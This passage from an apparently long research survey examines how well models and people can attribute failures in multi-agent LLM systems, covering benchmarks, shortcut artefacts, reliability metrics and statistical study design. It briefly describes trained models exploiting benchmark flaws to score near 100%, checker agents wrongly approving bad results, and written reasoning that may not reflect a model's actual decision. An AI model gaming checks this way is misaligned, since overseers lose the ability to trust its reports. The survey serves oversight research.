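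Accuracy also fell as traces got longer. The Magentic-One traces range from 5 to 130 steps, and on those with more than 90, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. Allowing an error of up to five steps either way raised the whole-trace method's accuracy to 43.1%, but that window covers about a fifth of a 50-step trace.

Answers that are unreliable for single runs can still be useful when combined over many runs. All three methods correctly found that Magentic-One's web-browsing agent made more decisive errors than any other agent. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first. But a method that always attributed the error to the busiest agent might also get this right.

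Published scores on several later benchmarks are higher. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports results for three of them, and results are also available for another, TraceElephant. The table gives the best score for a language model not trained on the benchmark's labels.

| Benchmark | What the model must name | Best such score |
|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant | Decisive step | 33.3%, with the option to rerun the system |
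| Who&When Pro, text-game agent | Faulty step | 58.8%, GPT-4.1 |
| AFTraj | First faulty turn | 60.7%, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Aegis | Exact set of faulty agents | 20.7%, GPT-4.1 |

These scores don't show that models have become better at diagnosis since Who&When, because the systems, the errors and the definition of a right answer have changed. On the 311 text-game traces, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 scored 57.2%, about the same as GPT-4.1.

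### Does a failure have one cause?

The definition of a decisive error leaves open what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues keep the steps before the mistake unchanged and adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes almost any mistake decisive, because a team that acts correctly from then on will succeed unless success is already impossible. The earliest decisive error would then be the first mistake, but the annotators had to look for the most severe mistakes, which may come later.

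Alternatively, we could correct one message and let the agents continue on their own, which makes the outcome random. Suppose the planner tells both workers to go ahead, and we replace this with an instruction to ask for the amounts first. If corrected replays succeed 70% of the time and uncorrected replays from the same point succeed 40% of the time, the planner's message matters. But one successful replay is weak evidence, since it would happen 40% of the time without the correction. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 42 replays of each kind. The Who&When labels come from experts reading the traces, so they don't estimate these probabilities.

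Researchers also disagree about which agent to blame when one fails to catch another's mistake. Suppose a checker must approve every change to an order, the planner gives both workers permission to write to the database, and the checker approves the exchange. Under the Who&When rule, the planner made the decisive error because its mistake came first. For TraceElephant, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Seeing the Whole Elephant*) instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable, so they would blame the checker for missing the chance to recover. Both rules are reasonable, but a model that follows one will score badly on a benchmark that uses the other.

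*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that some failures may have several valid explanations even under one rule. In its example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and so treats an early attempt to write code as the mistake. Another considers the code a sensible start and blames a later step. The paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 traces from 121 system configurations. Three experts independently marked every step as failure-inducing or not, gave a reason and described what the agent should have done. The benchmark ranks steps that all three marked as failure-inducing above steps that only some did. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases.

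In and colleagues report that models sampled several times find many of the causes that the experts name and give similar reasons. They conclude that earlier poor results came from benchmarks that accept only one answer, not from weak models. That is probably part of the explanation. Accepting several answers is fairer where experts genuinely disagree, but it also makes a correct guess more likely, so these scores need a random baseline with the same number of attempts.

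Disagreement among experts can't account for all of the models' errors. In the first round of labelling for TraceElephant, before any discussion, the experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. If near misses earned no credit, an alpha of 0.64 means that two experts chose the same step at least 64% of the time, while models matched the final labels on about 30% of steps.

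### What the trace leaves out

A trace can omit information that a reader needs to diagnose a failure. The traces in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not the full prompt it received. If a worker agent books the wrong return trip, the reader may be unable to tell whether it misread its instructions or received bad ones. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers can't reliably identify the cause from the agents' outputs alone.

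TraceElephant stores the missing inputs, the tool logs, the agents' settings and the system's code. It has 220 failed runs from two multi-agent systems and a single coding agent. The table shows how accuracy changes when parts of the record are hidden from an attribution agent that can search the trace. Metadata here means the task description and the system's set-up.

| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
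|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues describe the gain from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement, which is correct in relative terms. This is about 29 more steps found out of 220, a difference unlikely to be noise. Storing complete traces can therefore raise an attribution score substantially without a better model or a simpler system.

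Another method, which can rerun the system from a chosen point to check a tentative answer, raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more correct traces. Even if the two methods had different outcomes on only a tenth of the traces, the standard error of the gain would be about 2 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Randomness in the replays may be one reason it isn't larger.

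An agent's written reasoning can matter even more than its inputs. When Xu and Gao removed the recorded reasoning from the text-game traces, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 58.8% to about 15%. A company that hides its model's reasoning would make such runs much harder to diagnose. (The written reasoning may not reflect how the model actually reached its decision, but it evidently helps to locate these errors.)

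### High scores without diagnosis

Natural failures take a long time to label, so some benchmarks create failures whose cause is known. Who&When Pro inserts an instruction into an agent's prompt at one step to cause a mistake there, then lets the run continue. This produces thousands of labelled traces without experts, but the inserted mistakes may be recognisable by signs that natural mistakes lack.

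Xu and Gao propose four tests for this problem:

- Give a simple program only part of the trace and see whether it can still predict the label.
- Move or reword a suspected clue without changing the error, and see whether the model's answer changes.
- Measure the model's accuracy on the traces where a program that uses only the clue gets the answer wrong.
- Recalculate the scores with a different mix of failures or a different metric, and see whether the ranking changes.

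The text-game runs fail the first test badly. In one run, the agent says a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that it never found the book. Recognising this error should require comparing the two steps, yet a word-counting program that scored each step separately found the faulty step in all 311 traces. An even simpler rule is to choose the last step that contains any reasoning, which is right in 310 of the 311 traces because the steps after the inserted error contain none. The same kind of word-counting program found the faulty step in 95.2% of 3,276 traces from another agent system.

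Models trained on the benchmark's labels learn to depend on this flaw in the data, and they score far higher than untrained models. Xu and Gao trained two small Qwen models, which scored 99.7% or more, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error in place, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 lost 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Rewording the faulty step made almost no difference to either untrained model. The untrained models therefore don't seem to rely on these clues, and their scores of nearly 60% may well reflect real diagnosis.

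In AFTraj, the ranking depends on what share of the failures were inserted artificially. Its official test has 108 inserted errors and 55 natural failures. GPT-4.1 and a program that reads only the words of the current turn each find 82 of the 163, but only 36 of these are the same. The program finds 65.7% of the inserted errors, against 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but only 20.0% of the natural failures, against 54.5%. A benchmark with a larger share of natural failures would therefore put GPT-4.1 ahead. The type of task may also contribute to this difference, because all the coding failures are inserted and most of the failures in agent tasks are natural.

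Aegis, which asks a model to name every faulty agent in a conversation, shows how much the choice of metric matters. GPT-4.1 has a micro-F1 of 50.0%, barely above the 49.2% of a program that always blames every agent. If only an exactly correct set of agents counts, GPT-4.1 scores 20.7% and the program 1.5%. Blaming every agent is useless to a developer, so the exact score is a better guide here, although it gives no credit for finding two of three faulty agents.

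### Predicting a failure and preventing it

An explanation of why a system fails should help to predict new failures. Pitre and colleagues tried to predict premature consensus one round before it began. A program that used only the agents' answers and stated confidence did better than GPT-4.1-mini, which read the whole discussion so far. The program caught 69% of cases, and 60% of its warnings were right, while both figures were 46% for GPT-4.1-mini. Prediction can therefore succeed without reading the agents' messages. A model had also labelled the cases to be predicted, and a second labelling run reproduced those labels with a kappa of only 0.62, so even a perfect understanding of the debates would not have given a perfect score.

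Sun and colleagues made a similar attempt with their puzzle-solving pairs. They measured how much worse two copies of a model do when each sees half of a puzzle than one copy does with the whole puzzle. They could predict nearly half of the variation in this loss on new puzzles from the model's identity, the type of puzzle, and features such as message length and how often the agents disagreed. For a model they had left out of the data, they could predict which puzzles would cause larger losses but not how large the losses would be.

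The researchers then tested their explanation by changing the prompt. If pairs fail because they invent facts, don't ask questions, don't combine what they know and don't recompute the answer, telling them to avoid these mistakes should help. Adding four such instructions recovered about 38% of the loss (95% interval 24% to 52%). The researchers also removed one instruction at a time.

| Instructions in the prompt | Share of the loss recovered |
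|---|---|
| All four | 38% ± 14 |
| Without "use only stated facts" | 28% ± 15 |
| Without "ask your partner" | 18% ± 13 |
| Without "combine both halves" | 36% ± 14 |
| Without "recompute the answer" | 10% ± 13 |

From the labels alone, telling agents to combine both halves would have seemed the better remedy. Whether a pair had done so was the best single predictor of the loss, and knowing whether the receiving agent had recomputed the answer added almost nothing. But removing the instruction to combine made little difference, while removing the instruction to recompute eliminated most of the benefit. Failing to combine and failing to recompute usually occurred together, so the traces couldn't show which one to fix.

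A program scores the puzzles, so this kind of test doesn't depend on experts agreeing about a trace. It still measures the average effect of an instruction rather than the cause of any single failure, and 12.8% of the failed conversations showed none of the four faults. The puzzles also involve only two agents and have answers that a program can check. To tell whether a repair had worked for a team of ten writing a market report, researchers would first need a reliable way to grade the report.

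## Can such data show that capability rose while understanding lagged or kept pace?

The question compares two changes, so answering it takes at least four scores. Let C₁ and C₂ be a capability score, such as a pass rate, at an earlier and a later date, and let U₁ and U₂ be an understanding score, such as attribution accuracy, at the same dates. The quantity in dispute is

D = (C₂ − C₁) − (U₂ − U₁)

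D is above zero if the gap between capability and understanding widened, and zero or less if it didn't. Neither a rise in capability nor a low understanding score is enough by itself to establish which happened. For example, the 14.2% step accuracy on Who&When shows that models were bad at locating errors in 2025, but not whether they were catching up with the systems they had to explain or falling behind.

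### Eight points on 100 cases

Suppose a pass rate rises from 50% to 62% and attribution accuracy from 30% to 34%. Each of the four scores comes from 100 independent cases with one run each.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in capability | +12 points | 7.0 | −2 to +26 |
| Change in understanding | +4 points | 6.6 | −9 to +17 |
| D | +8 points | 9.6 | −11 to +27 |

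The variances of independent estimates add, so the standard error of D is √(7.0² + 6.6²), or 9.6 points. The data are consistent with a gap that widened by 20 points or narrowed by 10, so they support neither claim.

A study needs about 1,130 cases for each of the four scores to detect a true 8-point widening of the gap between capability and understanding with 80% power. Pairing and repeated runs mostly help measure the rise in capability. Even if both systems attempted the same tasks often enough to put that rise beyond doubt for those tasks, the understanding scores would still need about 530 failures at each date. The experts who labelled Who&When took 27 minutes per failure, so labelling 1,060 failures would take them nearly 500 hours.

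### No significant rise is not evidence of no rise

Now suppose the same percentages come from 200 cases per score. The rise in capability is significant, at 2.4 standard errors, and the rise in understanding is not, at 0.9. D is 1.2 standard errors from zero, with an interval from −5 to +21, so the data don't show that understanding lagged. But a paper could truthfully report the first two results, and many readers would conclude from them that it had.

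A test that finds no significant rise may be too weak to detect one. With 100 cases at each date, it would miss a real rise in attribution accuracy from 30% to 42% more than half the time, even though a rise of that size would match the rise in capability.

Researchers can test whether understanding kept pace with a non-inferiority test, the one-sided form of equivalence testing. They first choose a margin, the largest lag they would consider unimportant, say 5 points. The test starts by assuming that the true lag is at least that large, rather than that there is no lag. Researchers can reject this assumption at the 5% level, and conclude that understanding kept pace, if the upper end of a 90% interval for D falls below the margin. In the example with 100 cases, the upper end is about +24, so the data rule out only lags of more than 24 points.

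The stronger claim that both measures grew equally needs two such tests, one in each direction. It holds if the whole 90% interval lies between −5 and +5. The table gives the number of cases needed for 80% power. The last three rows assume that both scores truly rise by 12 points.

| What the study should show | Cases per score |
|---|---|
| The gap widened (true widening 8 points) | 1,130 |
| Understanding lagged by less than 10 points | 580 |
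| Understanding lagged by less than 5 points | 2,300 |
| The gap changed by less than 5 points in either direction | 3,200 |

Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the data. Otherwise, someone who saw that the interval's upper end was +24 could pick a margin of 25 and claim that understanding had kept pace. With a very large sample, the data can show both that understanding lagged and that it kept pace within the margin. If the interval for D runs from 1 to 4 points and the margin is 5, the gap widened, but by less than the amount chosen in advance as large enough to matter.

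### Errors that more runs do not remove

Collecting 3,000 cases per score would narrow the interval and leave several other errors as large as before.

The choice of scale can favour either claim, because a point of pass rate is not equivalent to a point of attribution accuracy. Suppose pass rate, the measure of capability, rises from 60% to 70%, and attribution accuracy, the measure of understanding, rises from 10% to 17%. In percentage points, the gap widens by 3, so understanding lagged. In odds (successes divided by failures), capability grows by a factor of 1.56 and understanding by 1.84, so understanding grew faster.

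One way around it is to combine both scores into a quantity that somebody cares about, such as the share of all runs that fail for a reason nobody can identify. In the example with 100 cases, that share falls from 50% × 70% = 35% to 38% × 66% = 25%. The developer has fewer unexplained failures to deal with, even though the estimated gap between the two scores widened. (This result is uncertain too. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 1.)

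Scores near a limit can't move much. A pass rate that starts at 95% can rise by only 5 points, which favours the claim that understanding kept pace. An understanding score near its maximum favours the claim that the gap widened. So does a score that stays near zero because the questions are too hard for moderately better explanations to raise it. For example, if capability rises from 20% to 80% while understanding starts at 60%, even perfect explanations would add only 40 points, so D would be positive no matter how much understanding improved.

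A stronger system also leaves a different mix of failures to explain. Suppose the old system fails 50 tasks. Thirty of these failures are easier to explain, with an attribution accuracy of 40%, and 20 are harder, with an accuracy of 15%, so the average is 30%. If the new system fixes 12 of the easier ones, the average falls to 27%, even though the explainer is as good as before on each kind of failure. This biases the comparison towards the claim that the gap between capability and understanding widened.

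Xu and Gao's results for AFTraj suggest how large such shifts can be. A classifier trained on a language model's internal activity found 77.8% of the artificially inserted errors and 30.9% of the natural failures. It scored 62.0% on the benchmark, where two-thirds of the failures are inserted, and would have scored about 54% if half were inserted.

The harder failures that remain should be counted when measuring how well people understand the systems they now use, but a study of whether people have become better at explaining failures should compare failures of the same kind.

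Upgrading the judge can hide a real improvement or create a false one. Suppose the old judge passes 90% of true successes and 30% of failures, while the new one passes 90% and 10%. A true rise in capability from 50% to 62% then appears as a fall from 60.0% to 59.6%. The stricter judge makes capability look flat, which favours the claim that understanding kept pace. A more lenient new judge would favour the claim that understanding lagged. Keeping the old judge can also favour that claim, because it may pass more of a stronger system's failures.

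When one model serves as both agent and explainer, an upgrade can raise both the capability and understanding scores. Understanding then appears to have kept pace, even though no person understands the system better. A smaller risk is that the explainer may share the blind spot that made the agent fail, which would make understanding appear to lag.

Changing the explainer can shift an understanding score by more than most trends would. On the same 220 failed runs in TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues identified the decisive step 12.9% of the time with a binary search and 33.3% of the time with an agent that could rerun the system. That 20-point gap is about five times the rise in the worked example. An agent that could only search the trace found the step in 26.1% of runs, and in 30.3% when it was told the correct answer to the task.

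Finally, developers often change the framework along with the model. A new framework with better tools raises capability and exaggerates how far the models have outgrown people's understanding of them. If it also keeps fuller records, failures become easier to locate, which favours the claim that understanding kept pace. A framework that hides the agents' reasoning has the opposite effect.

### Did reliability lag behind accuracy?

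*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared trends in accuracy and reliability over 24 months of model releases. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model ran five times on the 165 GAIA questions and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after an earlier check found errors in the other 24. Accuracy rose steadily, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

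Their overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

- Consistency is how similar the outcomes, actions and costs are when an agent repeats a task.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is one minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

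None of these metrics measures how well people understand a system. If a planner always gives both workers permission to change Mei Davis's order, the system fails the same way on every run, so it is perfectly consistent even if its developer has no idea why it fails. Conversely, people completely understand a fair die but still can't predict the next throw. Predictability comes closest to measuring understanding, because a user could rely on a well-calibrated agent's confidence to decide what to check. But it measures how accurately the agent forecasts its own success, and a person's forecast might be better or worse.

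The lag in reliability also depends on how the score is calculated. Resistance to tool failures and to format changes makes up two-ninths of the overall score, and most models were already close to the maximum on both, so that part had almost no room to rise.

A less obvious problem with the formula for consistent outcomes is that an agent's score can fall as the agent improves. If p is the agent's pass rate on a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails gets 1, the maximum, and the score then falls until the pass rate reaches 50%. Improving from a 10% pass rate to 50% lowers the score from 0.64 to 0, and it returns to 0.64 only at a 90% pass rate. Estimating p from five runs also shrinks every true change in the score by a fifth on average.

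Two features of the experiment probably also bias the results towards a lag. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models don't allow this and ran with their providers' default settings. Reasoning models tend to be newer, so sampling may have been more random for the newer models. This may matter little, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread between sweeps. The early models also include several small ones, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

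Other features can make a lag harder to detect. A model that passes half its tasks and always states 50% confidence has a predictability score of 0.75, while one that passes 90% and always states 90% confidence scores 0.91. The second model is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail, so the 16-point difference comes from accuracy alone.

Because these distortions pull in both directions, the separate components are more informative than the overall score. The models' average confidence moved closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA they got no better at telling successes from failures, and some of the most recent models got worse. That is decent evidence of uneven progress on one benchmark. The τ-bench trends are less reliable because they rest on 26 tasks. If those tasks vary as much as the retail tasks did, running each five times gives a standard error of about 7 points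 when the results are generalized to comparable tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent that never fails is reliable. For any other agent, accuracy alone doesn't show whether it fails on the same few tasks every time, which would make it much easier to repair. The same argument applies to understanding, since any imperfect system leaves failures to attribute.

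They used single agents and one framework per benchmark and list multi-agent systems as future work. Their results therefore can't show how the gap changed for teams of agents, even if we accept reliability as a stand-in for understanding.

### Do better base models make better teams?

Cemri and colleagues, who built the MAST list of failure types, wrote that better base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy", as quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes voting among agents as a remedy. Others often repeat this claim. They usually support it with the figure, given in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), that 79% of the observed failures came from specification and coordination rather than from the limits of the base model.

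The 79% is based on how annotators classified the failures, which doesn't establish what would fix them. A worker starting on a vague instruction without asking for clarification counts as a coordination failure, but a better model might well have asked. Orogat and colleagues found a case of this kind in CrewAI, where format errors ruined many of a small model's plans but none of the newest models' plans.

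*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the MAST list to label traces from agents that carry out investigations, and compared three base models. The agents needlessly repeated a step 86 times with GPT-OSS-120B and 36 times with Gemini 3 Flash. They wrongly approved a bad result in 94% of failed traces with GPT-OSS-120B and 66% with Gemini. They also did so in 50% of successful traces with GPT-OSS-120B and 14% with Gemini, so the model seems to affect how often this happens even in successful runs. Failures attributed to the system under MAST can evidently depend a lot on the model inside it.

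This doesn't refute Cemri and colleagues, because their claim is true if even one of the 14 failure types survives every upgrade. But read that way, the claim implies little about how fast teams of agents will improve and nothing about how well people understand them. If anything, it favours the view that understanding kept pace, because the less a better model helps a team, the less capability grows and the less people have to catch up on.

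Ma and colleagues similarly concluded from *MAESTRO* that upgrading the base model doesn't reliably make a multi-agent system more accurate. They ran three designs with six models. GPT-5-mini had the highest median accuracy at 81%, compared with 71% for GPT-4o-mini and 65% for GPT-5-nano. The Gemini models were around 66%, except Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which did worse.

In the same figures, GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-4o-mini, its predecessor in the same size class, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did better than Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The irregular pattern comes largely from comparing models of different sizes and from different companies. GPT-4o-mini had a mean accuracy of only 48%, far below its median, so it must have done very badly in some of the set-ups, which suggests that the effect of a set-up depends on the model.

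The test conditions may also have lowered the newer models' scores. Ma and colleagues stopped every run after ten minutes and limited each response to 8,192 tokens, and the GPT-5 models were slower than GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, so it graded its own answers. If each score is based on 20 runs, the minimum per system, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the difference between 65% and 71% could easily be due to chance.

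Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in a larger experiment, reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from three companies, as single agents and in four kinds of team, on six benchmarks, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same across 260 configurations. Average performance rose consistently with an index of the models' general capability in all three model families. The choice of team still mattered a great deal. Compared with a single agent, teams performed between 81% better, on a financial task that divides into parts, and 70% worse, on planning tasks where each step depends on the last.

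Kim and colleagues provide the better evidence because they tested a wider range of models and controlled more of the settings. A trend that is clear over a wide range can easily disappear among six small models. Their results make it likely that better models have raised the capability of multi-agent systems, which is one of the two changes in D.

### Measuring capability and understanding together

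None of the multi-agent studies described so far tracks both capability and understanding across model generations. The closest match, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), studied six vision models. It measured how well people could make sense of the models' internal features, meaning the visual patterns that activate parts of a model, and found no correlation between these scores and the models' performance on any of several benchmarks. Features that responded to a small, well-defined part of an image were easier to interpret than diffuse ones.

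If the true correlation is zero, more capable models are on average no easier to interpret, which favours the claim that the gap between capability and understanding widened. But with only six models, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% interval from about −0.8 to +0.8. The data therefore fit a strong relationship in either direction, and six models are too few to establish that interpretability is "orthogonal to task performance", as the paper describes it.

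By contrast, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that its models' predictions and all four interpretability metrics improved as computing power grew over a thousandfold range. The models were trained with an added component that represents human-understandable concepts. Capability and interpretability can therefore rise together, at least in models designed to be interpretable.

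The predictions and the metrics improve together, but it is hard to tell whether they keep pace, because prediction error and the metrics are on different scales. The metrics would also need to be tested with readers before a trend in them could count as a trend in what people understand. Both papers are about the internals of a single model, while a developer of a multi-agent system has to understand how several models affect one another.

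### Do large effects settle the matter?

Random noise is a concern for small changes, but recent progress has been too large for it to matter. If a pass rate goes from 20% to 80% on 100 tasks, the rise is more than ten standard errors. If attribution accuracy rises by only 10 points over the same period, D is 50 points, with a standard error of about 9.

But systematic errors can be just as large, and most of them affect the understanding scores. On the text-game traces, a flaw in the data and the removal of the recorded reasoning each made a difference of more than 40 points. A large rise in pass rate is credible when a program computes it on fixed tasks, but an equally large change in an understanding score could be an artefact.

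A large rise in capability doesn't by itself show whether understanding lagged or kept pace, though people who make this reply also tend to treat it as evidence. If understanding starts at 30%, it can rise by up to 70 points, so it could have kept pace with even a 60-point rise in capability. Finding out whether it did requires measuring understanding as well.

Researchers can ask how large a bias would have to be to overturn a result. Almost any one of the errors above would be enough to overturn the 8-point gap in the worked example. Overturning a 50-point gap would take several large errors that favour the same claim, which would be unlikely if the tasks, the judge and the explainer stayed the same at both dates.

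### A study that could support either claim

A suitable study would use about 160 tasks that a program can grade, hard enough that the newer systems still fail more than a third of the time. It would run two generations of models from the same company and price class in the same versions of three frameworks. Running each task three times with each combination of model generation and framework makes 2,880 runs. If the newer generation passes 62% of its 1,440 runs, it leaves about 550 failures, slightly more than the 530 that the calculation above requires. Failures on the same task resemble one another, so more tasks with fewer repeats would be better if the budget allows.

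Kim and colleagues have shown that researchers can cross models with team designs on this scale. The new study should also record the resources each run uses. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and calls to outside tools. Without this record, researchers couldn't tell whether a newer system passes more tasks simply because it uses more resources.

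For tasks that need a judge, the researchers would grade the runs of both generations with one fixed version of the judge, rather than take older scores from published papers. They would also check the judge against new human labels for runs from every system.

The understanding half needs human readers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining models, defines a measure that would suit it:

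explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Here the explanation could be half of a trace. Readers would predict whether the run will pass, or whether it would pass if the planner lost its permission to change orders, and a replay would provide the answer. A second group would make the same predictions from the task description alone. This control group is essential because a reader who always predicts success is right 50% of the time about the older systems and 62% about the newer ones, a gain of 12 points that requires no understanding. Subtracting the control group's accuracy removes that gain but adds the control group's noise. Even with two groups of equal size, the most efficient split, the study needs about four times as many predictions in total as one without a control group would need for the same precision.

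*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a similar measure for repairs, which is how much more often people fix an error when they have the explanation. Repair is a stricter test than prediction, since a reader might guess an outcome correctly but is unlikely to fix a team of agents by luck.

The same readers should work on both generations of systems without knowing which is which, so that differences in their skill don't affect the comparison. But people's tools for explaining systems also improve, and the claim that understanding kept pace is partly about those tools. The study can separate the effect of the tools from that of the system generation by giving some readers older tools and others newer ones. The scores below are invented to illustrate this.

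| Readers' accuracy above the control group | Older systems | Newer systems |
|---|---|---|
| With older tools | 30 points | 24 points |
| With newer tools | 42 points | 34 points |

People's understanding rose by 4 points in practice, from 30 with the older systems and tools at the earlier date to 34 with the newer systems and tools at the later date. The table shows that better tools raised understanding by 10 to 12 points, but the newer systems lowered it by 6 to 8 because they were harder to understand. Reporting only the 30 and the 34 would hide both effects.

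Before the first run, the researchers would publish their scale, margin and rules for each conclusion. They would conclude that the gap widened if the 95% interval for D lies entirely above zero, and that understanding kept pace if the upper end of the 90% interval lies below the margin. If neither condition holds, the study is inconclusive. The researchers should also report D separately for each framework, because a gap that widens in one and narrows in another may have more to do with the frameworks than with the models.
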